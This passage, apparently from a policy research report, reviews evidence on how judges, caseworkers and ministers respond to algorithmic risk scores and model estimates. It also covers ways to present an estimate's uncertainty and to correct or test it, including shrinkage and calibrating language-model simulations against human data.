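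One reason judges departed from the risk scores was that they did not want to follow them for young defendants. Youth is among the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants scored high, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After risk assessment began, the probability of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. Someone who judged the courts only by reoffending would call this under-reliance, but a judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old would disagree, even if the predictions were better.

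The score may also have given judges little new information. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' own predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending.

Racial disparities did not measurably change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the score. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. This difference in leniency resembles the selective adherence that the Dutch school-board experiments looked for, but it occurred in real sentencing decisions.

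Virginia also used a different score to predict reoffending by sex offenders. It was meant to allow longer sentences for those at high risk and could only raise the recommended maximum, but sentences fell on average. In interviews, many judges said that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically, so they could be lenient without taking all the blame if the offender reoffended.

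### Bail in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a policy change in Kentucky to test the idea that people follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Before the change, judges already had access to a risk score that predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. From March 2011, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, defendants with 0 to 5 points were classed as "low risk", those with 6 to 13 as "moderate" and those with 14 to 24 as "high". In June 2011 the state began to recommend that judges not demand money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it did not change how the scores were calculated.

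Under the new policy, judges decided not to demand money bail about 50 per cent more often for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk ones. Some of this increase could have come from the scores themselves, because the policy also required judges to consider them, and Albright estimates that judges had previously used them in only about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendations alone still raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants close to the high-risk cutoff. They should have had no effect if judges had cared only about the information in the score.

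A second test used minor cases in which the defendant had none of the score's risk factors. Any judge could see that these defendants were low-risk, so the score added almost no information. Lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright interprets the results as evidence that recommendations protect judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's advice. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since judges may instead have taken the recommendation as what the state now wanted them to do.

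Either way, Kentucky's judges changed their decisions without learning much about the defendants. The same could happen in the ministry. An official who privately expects the training course to raise employment by 3 points, and knows that it needs 4 to break even, might still fund it because she could cite a model's estimate of 8 in her defence if the course failed. Comparing her beliefs before and after she read the estimate would reveal no anchoring, even though the estimate had changed her decision.

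Changing the kind of bail does not necessarily change who stays in jail, because some defendants could have paid money bail and been released anyway. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that risk assessment had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky or Virginia, and that judges varied widely in how they responded to it.

### When judges and the score disagree

A judge who overrides a risk score might know something the score leaves out, or might be making a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined this question for bail judges who had a score predicting misconduct before trial. When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of them did worse than it would have done, and most did no better than if they had overridden recommendations at random. These judges could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so they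 had less justification than Virginia's judges for pursuing other aims.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues got less favourable results for an algorithm when they tested the Public Safety Assessment, another risk score that predicts misconduct before trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) describes the design, in which a single judge saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones. The recommendations did not make the judge better at deciding who needed cash bail, and replacing the judge with the score would have made the decisions worse. One judge may not be typical, but the contrast with the other study is a reason not to assume that overriding an algorithm is usually right or usually wrong.

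### Screening reports of child abuse

Child-protection agencies receive far more reports than they can investigate. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a county in the western United States whose software gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The software used past records to predict future harm or involvement with the agency.

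Because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. The study used this difference to estimate the score's effect, drawing on about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose a less intrusive kind of inquiry, but they treated high-risk reports much as before. The changes were small and faded over time.

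Low scores may have protected these teams from blame, as Stevenson and Doleac suggest they did for judges. Failing to investigate a report about a child who is later seriously harmed can be disastrous for an agency, so staff have reason to investigate too much. Another explanation is that staff would have investigated most high-risk reports without the score, so it could change few of those decisions.

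The clearest improvement in outcomes comes from a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in a similar setting. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, giving staff a risk score made the agency's interventions more accurate, reduced hospital-reported injuries, and narrowed racial and economic gaps in who faced intervention. The score again predicted harm, not the effect of intervening, so a prediction can help officials even when it isn't the number they ideally need. But a comparison of 121 American counties found no clear effect of such tools on later assessments for maltreatment.

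Staff can sometimes recognise a wrong score. At one child-abuse hotline, a technical fault made the software show the wrong risk score for some reports, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones. They had also heard the caller's account, so they could check the score against it. The ministry official has no such independent evidence about what a training course will do unless someone puts a trial report in her file.

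### Why override rates are hard to interpret

Agencies often measure how much their staff depend on a model by counting how often staff override it. A low override rate can result from automation bias or from several other causes.

A low override rate may simply mean that staff agree with the model. Suppose a caseworker and a model each make the right yes-or-no decision 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right in 81 per cent of cases and both wrong in 1 per cent, so they will agree 82 per cent of the time. A caseworker who never looked at the model's output would appear to override it in only 18 per cent of cases. If both relied on the same records, they would probably agree even more often.

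Staff may also follow a model's output even when they disagree with it. Child-protection workers might fear being blamed if they ignored a high score and a child was hurt. Immigration officers in the United States almost never overrode their software's recommendations to detain someone, which may reflect their lack of independence more than their trust in the software. A worker with a hundred other cases might follow a score because checking it would mean neglecting someone else. Training people to recognise automation bias would do little to relieve these pressures.

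People can override a model often and still be influenced by it. Virginia's judges overrode 57 per cent of recommendations for diversion, yet the jump in sentencing outcomes at the cutoff for a recommendation shows that the recommendations changed many sentences. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) describes personal, professional and organisational pressures that lead pretrial officers to override a score predicting a defendant's behaviour.

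The Swiss experiment avoided the problem by measuring how often the comparison group's choices matched predictions it had never seen. Without that group, the 12 per cent match rate might have suggested that caseworkers took the model's advice about one time in eight, when its real influence was close to zero. Although a comparison group shows how much people respond to a model, it does not show whether that response is excessive.

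### How a trial can change the response it measures

The design of a trial can affect how much officials use a model. In the Dane County trial, the judge saw the score in only half of the cases. Raji and Liu argue that people like to decide consistently, so a judge who often has to work without a score may pay less attention to the score when it appears.

They describe this with a simple model. When the recommendation differs from what the judge would have decided alone, she follows it with a probability that rises with the share of her cases that come with a score. Suppose that this probability is 0.2 plus 0.4 times that share, and that following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers could test the score on two similar judges in either of two ways:

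| Design | Chance of following a recommendation | Measured effect on detention |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges see the score in half of their cases | 0.4 | 8 points |
| One judge always sees the score and the other never does | 0.6 | 12 points |

If the state intends to show the score in every case, it needs the 12-point figure, which the first design will underestimate.

A trial can also overestimate the effect that software would have in full use. A judge who can detain only a limited number of people may stop responding if the software labels too many defendants high-risk, and she would see fewer of these labels in a trial that showed her the score in half of her cases. Raji and Liu also consider judges who trust a score less after seeing it make mistakes, much as Dietvorst's participants did. A trial of an early, inaccurate version could then underestimate how much people would use a better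 one.

Imai and colleagues tested whether the judge's decision in one case depended on whether earlier cases came with a score, and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test would miss the problem, because it changes which cases come with a score but keeps the overall share at half, and in their model the problem depends on the overall share.

To see how large the distortion could be, the researchers simulated several judges using the Dane County data. Changing how often each judge saw the score altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The researchers programmed how the simulated judges behaved, so the results show what would happen if real judges reacted the same way, but aren't evidence that they do.

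They mainly recommend randomising decision makers as well as cases. The Swiss experiment had already randomised caseworkers, because its designers expected that someone who saw predictions for some clients would apply them to others. Seeing predictions for only some clients therefore can't explain why Swiss caseworkers ignored the model, though the fear of losing control over decisions might. Such partial exposure could help explain the small effects in the child-protection study, where the scores disappeared every afternoon. A trial that randomises decision makers needs many of them, since two judges may differ for reasons unrelated to the scores.

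### From a caseload to one national decision

Judges in Virginia and caseworkers at the child-protection agency responded less to the scores over time. Their stronger early responses may be the better guide to how a minister would react when deciding only once whether to fund a national training course. But a new tool can also attract attention that one of many estimates in a briefing will not.

The minister also has no caseload, so she won't tire of repeated warnings, and she can ask her staff to spend a week checking one estimate. If she follows it without a check, lack of time is a weaker excuse for her than for someone who screens reports of child abuse all morning.

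A minister will learn much less from her decisions than a bail judge does. The judge can find out within months whether a defendant she released came back to court, and she has many cases in which to notice a pattern. A minister gets no such feedback from one national programme with no comparison group.

Researchers cannot measure an official's bias from a single choice. They could give many officials the same file, with and without the model's estimate, and compare their recommendations. But this would have the same weakness as the survey experiments, because no jobseeker's future would depend on the recommendations.

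The findings about blame and aims seem more likely to carry over, since neither depends on repetition. A minister whose decision will be in the newspapers has at least as much reason as a Kentucky judge to want a recommendation to point to. She may also want things the estimate doesn't measure, such as keeping a college open in a town that has lost its main employer. If she funds the course there despite a sound estimate of 2 points, an analyst who looks only at employment will conclude that she ignored the model, even though she may have believed the estimate and decided the college was worth the money.

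## Presenting estimates so that uncertainty counts

The analyst who writes a minister's briefing can choose how to present the 8-point estimate, though he can't change her aims or protect her from blame. His choice can affect how much weight she gives the estimate and whether she notices its margin of error. Researchers have tested several formats on officials and the public, but none of these experiments used an estimate from a machine-learning model.

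A format that makes people respond more to every estimate will improve the judgement of an official who ignores evidence but worsen the judgement of one who already relies on it too much. The analyst therefore needs to know which mistake each format corrects.

### One effect in six formats

The analyst can describe the training course's effect in any of these ways. The intervals are for a trial with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and don't include any uncertainty about the 54 per cent who would be in work without the course.

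| Format | Estimate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 8 points | 0.2 to 15.8 points |
| Percentage change | 15% more people in work | 0.4% to 29% |
| Comparison with the baseline | 62% in work instead of 54% | 54.2% to 69.8% |
| Standard deviations | 0.16 | 0.004 to 0.32 |
| People | 80 more in work per 1,000 trainees | 2 to 158 |
| Places needed for each extra person in work | 12.5 | 6 to 500 |

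Readers should make the same decision however an effect is expressed, but local officials did not in a conjoint experiment by Spohn and colleagues. Officials who judged housing programmes read that a fictional city had an eviction rate of 6 per cent and that rates in similar cities had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The same large effect could appear as a fall of 0.5 standard deviations, 1.5 percentage points or 25 per cent. Across the three policy areas, officials were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects when they saw a percentage change than when they saw percentage points or standard deviations. This difference was more than twice the effect of making a result statistically significant.

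This doesn't show which format led to better decisions. The housing officials could have worked that out, because they also knew that the city paid $5,000 to shelter an evicted person until she found a new home. If everyone evicted needs a shelter bed, a fall of 1.5 points saves $75 per participant, well above the programme's cost of $20 per participant. A fall from 6 to 5.7 per cent saves only $15. An official can't tell from "25 per cent lower" or "5 per cent lower" alone whether a programme is worth its price.

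Percentage changes are especially misleading when baselines differ. A course that raises employment from 10 to 14 per cent has increased it by 40 per cent, but it gets only half as many people into work as a course of the same size that raises it from 54 to 62 per cent. Reporting the number of extra people in work per 1,000 trainees for every option would prevent readers from mistaking the first course for the more effective one. It would not reduce variance neglect, because a reader can ignore a range of 2 to 158 people as easily as a range of 0.2 to 15.8 percentage points.

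### Sample sizes in place of intervals

Readers may neglect variance partly because they find confidence intervals hard to understand. Vivalt and Coville tested this on 877 online workers, because they couldn't set the officials at their workshops anything that looked like a numerical exercise. Each worker stated her beliefs about a programme's effect, then said how many of her 100 tokens she would pay to see the result of a replication before guessing again. Accurate guesses earned a bonus, and unspent tokens were worth money too. The replications differed in precision, which the researchers expressed in three equivalent ways:

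| How workers learned the precision | Average bid, most precise result | Average bid, least precise result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent interval | 22.4 tokens | 17.4 tokens | 5.0 |
| 99 per cent interval | 24.0 tokens | 18.5 tokens | 5.5 |
| Sample size | 25.9 tokens | 14.6 tokens | 11.3 |
| Correct bids by Bayes' rule | 39.8 tokens | 4.9 tokens | 34.9 |

Workers distinguished between precise and imprecise results about twice as sharply when they saw sample sizes, but still only a third as sharply as they should have. They also paid more for a 99 per cent interval than for a 95 per cent one containing the same information, perhaps because they took the higher percentage as a sign of quality.

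About 90 per cent of the workers failed the attention checks, so the results come from an unusually careful minority. Officials may respond differently. In *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials were 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study as a guide if it covered 2,000 students instead of 500. Sample size mattered much less in Spohn and colleagues' longer tables.

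Reporting a raw sample size with a model's estimate could mislead policymakers. A causal forest's 100,000 records might include only forty people like those the course is for, and sample size doesn't measure bias. A language model's forecast for an untested course has no sample.

Analysts could report the size of the trial that would have the same total error as the model's estimate. In the earlier example, a trial with 4,800 people in each group has a standard error of 1 point. If unrecorded differences typically shift the causal forest's estimate by another 3 points, its total error matches that of a trial with about 480 people in each group. The analyst could then describe the estimate as "about as reliable as a trial of 960 people", however many records the forest had used. Nobody in these experiments saw such a figure, and its accuracy would depend on the analyst's guess about the effect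 of unrecorded differences.

### Showing more of the range

Vivalt and Coville's other presentation experiment did include policymakers, along with practitioners and researchers, but it used a warm-up question about temperature instead of a policy effect. One group saw only a point estimate, and a second also saw a confidence interval. A third saw both of these and the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of a distribution. A fourth saw all of this and the highest and lowest values.

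Participants who saw everything gave the new information the most weight. Counting only weights between 0 and 1, those who saw the point estimate alone gave it 0.13 less. Adding the confidence interval narrowed this gap only slightly, to 0.10, and adding the interquartile range as well narrowed it to 0.02.

Vivalt and Coville don't claim that the extra weight was correct. They suggest that more detail could help when an analyst has bad news, since people tend to give bad news too little weight. But an official who already moves halfway towards the noisy estimate of 8 points needs to give it less weight. Increasing her weight from 0.50 to 0.58 would move her belief from 5 points to 5.5, when it should be 3.2.

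The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the error distribution, could also make the noisy estimate look safe. With a standard error of 4, it runs from 5.3 to 10.7 points, entirely above the break-even point of 4. The 95 per cent interval, from 0.2 to 15.8, makes the risk of a loss much clearer. An analyst who prints both should label them carefully, because a hurried reader may remember only the narrower one.

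### Side-by-side comparisons and an impact calculator

Officials can also respond too little to the size of an effect. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked federal employees at 22 American agencies for the highest price at which they would fund each of six invented programmes. There were 191 respondents according to the paper and 192 according to *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a summary by the Office of Evaluation Sciences, the government office that ran the survey. Most respondents were senior staff who work with evidence.

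The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the measured result was the final goal or only a step towards it. Toma and Bell combined these three factors into person-years of benefit. For example, an advert might reach a million people and persuade an extra 10 per cent of them to click. If one in a hundred of those extra clickers then joins a health group for a year, the programme produces 1,000 person-years.

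The elasticity of officials' valuations is roughly the percentage change in the price an official would pay for a programme for each 1 per cent change in its impact. With an elasticity of 1, an official would value a programme with twice the impact twice as much. The measured elasticity was 0.33, so officials valued a programme with a thousand times the impact only about ten times as much.

Some of this may reflect genuine preferences, such as wanting to launch a new programme whatever its size. But two decision aids raised the elasticity without adding any information about a programme. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised it by 0.26, to 0.59, and an "impact calculator", which gave the annual cost per person helped at each possible price, raised it by 0.20, to 0.53. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that when Toma and Bell asked members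 of the public how much people's valuations would rise if a programme's impact rose tenfold, the most common answer was tenfold.

Both aids worked mainly by lowering officials' valuations of low-impact programmes. The effect didn't carry over to later decisions made without an aid, so a ministry would have to include one in every briefing. In a separate experiment with 500 members of the public, the two aids together raised the elasticity from 0.21 to about 0.60, more than either did alone.

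The side-by-side result may partly reflect how easy the comparison was. The two versions differed in only one feature, and one was always the best version of the programme. Officials could give that version a higher price without judging how much better it was, and they distinguished less well between the three weaker versions. A minister choosing between a training course and a wage subsidy would seldom find one option so obviously better.

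### Whether the extra certainty was justified

The aids also made many officials more certain of their answers. With the side-by-side display, 41 per cent felt more certain and 14 per cent felt less certain. With the calculator, 46 per cent felt more certain and 13 per cent felt less certain.

Some of this extra certainty was reasonable, because Toma and Bell had told participants to assume that each programme would run exactly as described and had given no margins of error. The main difficulty was turning an impact into a price, and the aids helped with that. In a real briefing the effect itself is uncertain, and easier arithmetic doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The experiment can't show whether officials would mistake confidence in the arithmetic for confidence in the effect, but an example shows how they could.

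Suppose a place on the training course costs $1,000. A calculator that uses the estimate of 8 points will show a cost of $12,500 for each extra person in work, whether the standard error is 4 points or 1. The break-even point of 4 means that the ministry values each extra person in work at $25,000, so the course looks like a bargain in both cases. After weighing the evidence, the official should expect an effect of 3.2 points if the standard error is 4, and 6.8 points if it is 1. A calculator that used those figures would show costs of $31,250 and about $14,700, so the course would be good value only with the smaller standard error.

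When officials are more sensitive to impact, an exaggerated estimate also distorts their valuations more. An estimate that is twice the true effect raises an official's valuation by about 26 per cent at an elasticity of 0.33, and by about 44 per cent at 0.53. These aids therefore help most when someone has already checked the estimate. An official might not check it herself if she is subject to the halo effect and thinks better of a study because it found a large effect.

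The calculator also needs a programme's cost as an input. Spohn and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to examine nearly 16,000 research documents aimed at or useful to policymakers, and found that only about 30 per cent included costs. They warn that the model's coding of the documents may contain errors.

### Explaining where the number came from

A short account of the method could help officials who dismiss a figure because they don't understand it. Nakajima asked 2,079 state and local education officials to predict how much charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would raise maths scores in an American city. On average, they predicted a gain of about 0.03 standard deviations. Some then saw researchers' estimate of 0.25, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.34. Others saw the same figures with a brief explanation of how the researchers had used school admission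 lotteries to obtain them.

| What officials saw | Weight on the estimate at first | Weight six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimate | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| The same estimate with an explanation | 34.3% | 20.2% |

The explanation made no difference at first, but it made the change in beliefs last longer. Anchoring on the number can't easily account for this, because both groups saw the same number. Those who read the explanation were also more likely to mention research when Nakajima later asked what had informed their views on charter schools.

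Remembering the evidence was probably an improvement, because a later evaluation of the real expansion that Nakajima had based the question on found an effect of 0.22, close to the researchers' 0.25. However, the explanation did not significantly change the priority officials gave charter schools in recommendations to their own agencies.

The experiment tested only an explanation of a good study. It can't show whether officials would give less weight to a weak study after reading how it worked, or whether any clear explanation makes a number more memorable. A fluent description of a causal forest might make its estimate more memorable, which would increase reliance on a poor estimate as much as on a good one.

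A useful explanation should therefore include the method's main weakness. For the training course, it might read: "The model compared trainees with other jobseekers of similar age, schooling and past earnings. It could not adjust for how keen people were to find work, so the estimate may be too high." Most officials could probably follow this, since about 70 per cent of Nakajima's sample correctly answered a test question about confounding, the problem described in the second sentence. Researchers could test the wording by giving some officials this explanation and others a description of a lottery trial, with the same estimate in both. If the explanations work, officials who read about the lottery trial should shift their views further towards the estimate.

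### Whether a range reduces trust

Analysts sometimes leave out the range because they fear that readers will stop trusting the number. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether communicating uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 members of the public, including one on the BBC News website, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*.

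People noticed the uncertainty when they saw a range or an explicit statement in words, but not when the only sign was a word such as "estimated" or "about". Changing "8 points" to "about 8 points" in the briefing would therefore probably achieve little. Explicit statements slightly reduced trust, but there was little evidence that numerical ranges backfired. Calling the figure an estimate and giving its range worked best.

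These experiments used facts such as official statistics, whose true values already exist. Forecasts of a policy's effects may be different. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes mixed results from other research, including a study of estimates of future COVID-19 deaths. In that study, people who saw a range expressed less general trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. This is closer to the situation of a policymaker reading a model's forecast, although the study also tested the public rather than policymakers.

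Showing uncertainty should lower an official's trust in some numbers. She should give the noisy estimate of 8 points a quarter of the weight she gives the precise one, so a format that left her trust in both unchanged would have failed. A format would do harm if it also made her distrust the analyst and go back to guessing. Experiments that measure only average trust can't show whether readers have become suitably cautious or have started to ignore the analysis.

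### Ranges for averages and for individuals

The interval around an average effect can be narrow while the effects on individuals vary widely, and Zhang and colleagues found that even experts confuse uncertainty about the average with variation between people. In an example from *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025), the average benefit is 0.25 and its interval extends only 0.01 either side. If individual effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.50, the treatment harms 31 per cent of people. The paper recommends reporting a prediction interval as well as the interval around the average. A prediction interval is the range likely to contain the effect on one randomly chosen person.

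*Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) illustrates how much the interval for an average effect can differ from the interval for one person's effect. In a simulated trial with 50,000 people, a treatment cures 3 per cent, hurts 1 per cent and does nothing for the other 96 per cent. The estimated average effect is 1.98 percentage points, with an interval from 1.74 to 2.23, so the treatment clearly helps on average. But the 95 per cent prediction interval for one person contains only zero, because the treatment has no effect on more than 95 per cent of people.

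A prediction interval is useful to an adviser who might otherwise promise a jobseeker that the course will get her a job, but it could mislead the minister. Suppose the course gets an extra 4.5 people in every 100 into work and harms nobody. It has no effect on the other 95.5, so a 95 per cent prediction interval could contain only zero, even though the course more than pays for itself.

An analyst who prints both ranges should say that the range for the average is meant for the minister and the range for individuals is meant for the adviser. The analyst should also say that the range for individuals depends on assumptions, because a trial can measure only the difference between the number of people the course helped and the number it harmed, not either number separately.

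### The chance that the course pays for itself

The analyst could report the chance that the effect exceeds the break-even point, so that the official doesn't have to weigh the estimate against its margin of error. This addresses variance neglect directly, because the margin of error changes the main number instead of appearing beside it.

For the noisy estimate, the official's prior of 2 points and the estimate of 8 combine to give a belief of 3.2. The variance of that belief is the product of the prior and estimate variances divided by their sum, or 4 × 16 / 20 = 3.2, so its standard deviation is about 1.8 points. The break-even point is 0.8 points higher than her belief, or 0.45 standard deviations, and about 33 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that. The same calculation for the precise estimate gives over 99 per cent:

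| Estimate of 8 points | Correct belief | Chance that the effect is above 4 points | Chance if the analyst ignores the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of 4 | 3.2 points | 33% | 84% |
| Standard error of 1 | 6.8 points | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Standard error of 1, plus a typical unrecorded error of 3 | 3.7 points | 43% | 90% |

An official who treats every estimate of 8 the same would find it hard to ignore the difference between a 33 and a 99 per cent chance. The percentage also changes gradually, unlike a "cost-effective" label with a cutoff. A 33 per cent chance reminds her that turning down the course could be a mistake, which is a reason to consider a trial before deciding.

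The main weakness is that the probability depends on the model's assumptions. If unrecorded differences between trainees and others typically shift the estimate by 3 points, the chance that the course pays for itself is 43 per cent, but software that uses only the standard error of 1 will still print "over 99 per cent". That figure looks even more conclusive than "8 points". It could increase automation bias by persuading the official that she needn't open the trial report in the file.

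The result also depends on whose prior the analyst uses. The noisy estimate gives a 33 per cent chance with the official's prior and 84 per cent without it. A colleague who had expected 4 points, with the same uncertainty, would get 67 per cent. An analyst could therefore choose a prior that favoured the course, and a reader who saw only the result could not tell.

He can make this harder to hide by printing several results with their assumptions. For the causal forest, the line might read: "Over 99 per cent if the records include everything that affects both who takes the course and who finds work, and 43 per cent if unrecorded differences typically shift the estimate by 3 points. Both figures assume we expected an effect of about 2 points beforehand." Officials may still remember only the larger percentage, but the line gives the minister a reason to ask her staff how much the records leave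 out.

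## Changing the model and the decision procedure

An official must still decide how much weight to give even a well-presented estimate, and the experiments suggest that many readers do this badly. The analyst could do more of the weighing by correcting the estimate before the official sees it. The ministry could also change when she forms her own view, what training she gets and how much freedom she has to depart from a rule.

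### Moving an estimate towards past results

Shrinkage means moving an estimate towards the average effect of similar past programmes, and moving it further when the estimate is noisier. The calculation is the same as for k, except that the prior comes from a record of results instead of one person's guess.

The analyst first has to estimate how much the true effects of programmes vary. Suppose evaluations of earlier training courses had standard errors of about 4 points, and their estimates averaged 2 points with a standard deviation of 4.5. The variance of the estimates is then about 20, of which chance accounts for 16. The remaining 4 is the variance of the true effects, so their standard deviation is 2. This average and standard deviation match the official's own prior, so the noisy estimate of 8 points again becomes 3.2 and the precise one 6.8.

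Shrinking every option's estimate toward the past average before comparing them also corrects for the winner's curse, as long as the past evaluations are representative. If ministries published only the evaluations that found benefits, the past average would be too high, and so would the shrunk estimates.

A reader who doesn't know about the correction may make it again. If the official takes 3.2 for a raw estimate with a standard error of 4, she will give it a weight of 0.2 and move from her prior of 2 to only 2.24. The original estimate of 8 then has a weight of 0.04, a fifth of what it deserves. The table shows what three readers who start from 2 would believe:

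| Reader | Raw 8, standard error 4 | Raw 8, standard error 1 | Shrunk to 3.2 | Shrunk to 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the printed number | 8 | 8 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Moves halfway | 5 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Applies the correct k for a raw estimate | 3.2 | 6.8 | 2.24 | 5.84 |

With a break-even point of 4, the first two readers wrongly fund the noisy course when they see raw estimates. All three decide correctly when they see shrunk estimates, even though two of them discount those estimates again. But if the break-even point were 5, the halfway reader would wrongly turn down the precise course.

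The analyst can prevent double discounting by printing both numbers: "The trial found 8 points. Allowing for its size and the results of earlier courses, our best estimate is 3.2." The official should still adjust the 3.2 for anything she knows that isn't in the record, such as a factory about to open nearby.

### When to give no estimate

Showing a very poor estimate to a reader who uses k correctly does no harm, because she can ignore it. The halfway reader moves halfway towards any estimate he sees, so a poor one can make his judgement worse. His average squared error is 4, the variance of the true effects, if he stays at his prior, and 1 + s²/4 if he moves halfway towards an estimate with standard error s. Seeing the estimate therefore helps him only if s is below about 3.5 points. With a standard error of 4, his average squared error rises from 4 to 5.

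Shrinking the noisy estimate first lowers it to 3.4, so the analyst should prefer shrinking an estimate to giving none whenever he knows roughly how large the errors are. Giving none makes more sense when he doesn't, as with a language model's forecast for a kind of programme on which there is no record of its past errors.

He should also say why the estimate is missing. Otherwise, an official might read the gap as "no effect" or rely on an expert who is even less accurate.

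### Testing a rule without the model that chose it

Shrinkage corrects the estimated effect of a course, but a ministry may also want to know how well a rule for allocating places would work. Bastani and colleagues recommend testing such a rule on people whose records were not used to choose it, using their actual outcomes instead of a model's predictions.

Suppose a lottery gave half of the applicants a place on the course, and a causal forest trained on some of them recommends giving places only to the long-term unemployed. The analyst can test this rule on 2,000 other applicants, half of them long-term unemployed. The lottery treated about 1,000 of them as the rule would have: 500 long-term unemployed people who won a place and 500 others who did not. If 52 per cent of the first group and 68 per cent of the second are in work, 60 per cent of applicants would be in work under the rule.

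Statisticians call this method inverse probability weighting, because it gives more weight to people whose actual assignment was unlikely. As with the refugees, avoiding the model's predictions makes the result less precise. The 60 per cent estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. If the rule had to choose among 43 towns, only about 47 of the 2,000 people would have been assigned to the town it chose for them, and the standard error would be about 7 points.

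If caseworkers rather than a lottery assigned the places, the analyst would have to estimate each person's chance of getting one, and unrecorded differences between people could bias the result again. Bastani and colleagues point to newer methods that reduce the noise, for example by looking for the rule whose improvement is most certain rather than the one with the highest estimated benefit.

### Checking simulated people against real ones

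A language model's simulated trial needs a different test, because its participants have no real outcomes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of testing such a trial with human data. In heuristic validation, researchers compare simulated with human results in some studies and, if they are similar enough, trust the simulation in others. In statistical calibration, they use human data from the study in question to measure the model's error, then subtract it from the model's estimate.

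They argue that heuristic validation is useful for exploring ideas but can't guarantee an unbiased estimate of an effect. In one of the studies they review, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects in 156 experiments, but also produced significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where the human studies had found none. A ministry that screened ideas with such a model could therefore conclude that most of them work, including many that have no effect.

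High accuracy on individual answers doesn't solve this. In a simulation by other researchers, a model labelled 90 per cent of cases correctly, but the relationship estimated from its labels was off by about 30 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. The errors were related to the characteristic under study, so a larger sample would not have averaged them out.

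The model's training data may also have included the test studies, which would make its measured accuracy higher than its accuracy on new studies. One solution is to list every programme of interest, choose some at random for human trials, and use part of those results to tune the prompts and the rest to measure accuracy. The measured accuracy then holds for the whole list even if the model has memorised results for some of the programmes, but it may not hold for programmes outside the list.

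Calibration avoids having to assume that the model is accurate. One version, prediction-powered inference, uses this formula:

corrected estimate = human estimate − λ × (model's prediction for the people studied − model's prediction for a much larger group)

Suppose a pilot with real people finds an effect of 5 points. The model predicts 9 for the same people and 8 for 50,000 others like them. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 5 − (9 − 8) = 4. This is the same as taking the model's prediction for the larger group, 8, and subtracting the 4 points by which it was too high in the pilot. Software sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are barely correlated with real outcomes, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays near 5.

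The gain in precision has been small so far. In one study, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones improved precision by no more than adding 1,275 human decisions would have. An improvement of that size would reduce a standard error of 4 points to about 3.8. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the model's bias reliably would be just as satisfied with the human data alone.

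### Using predictions inside a trial

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, apply the same idea to randomised trials. They consider trials that measure outcomes for only some participants but have a model's predictions for all of them. They derive estimates of the average effect that stay unbiased while the predictions reduce chance variation, and provide software for dividing a budget between collecting human data and generating predictions.

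A bad model does little harm here because a lottery decides who gets a place. Suppose the model predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work from her age and past earnings, and every prediction is 20 percentage points too high. The error is the same for those who won a place and those who lost, so it cancels when the analyst compares the two groups. Accurate predictions help by accounting for differences in people's chances of finding work anyway, which removes part of the noise from the comparison.

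*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2025) combines the predictions of several models with an ordinary analysis of a randomized trial. In large samples, the method is at least as precise as the ordinary analysis, even if every model is badly biased. In tests on data from real experiments, cut down to 75 participants each, it matched the ordinary analysis's precision with up to 20 per cent fewer participants.

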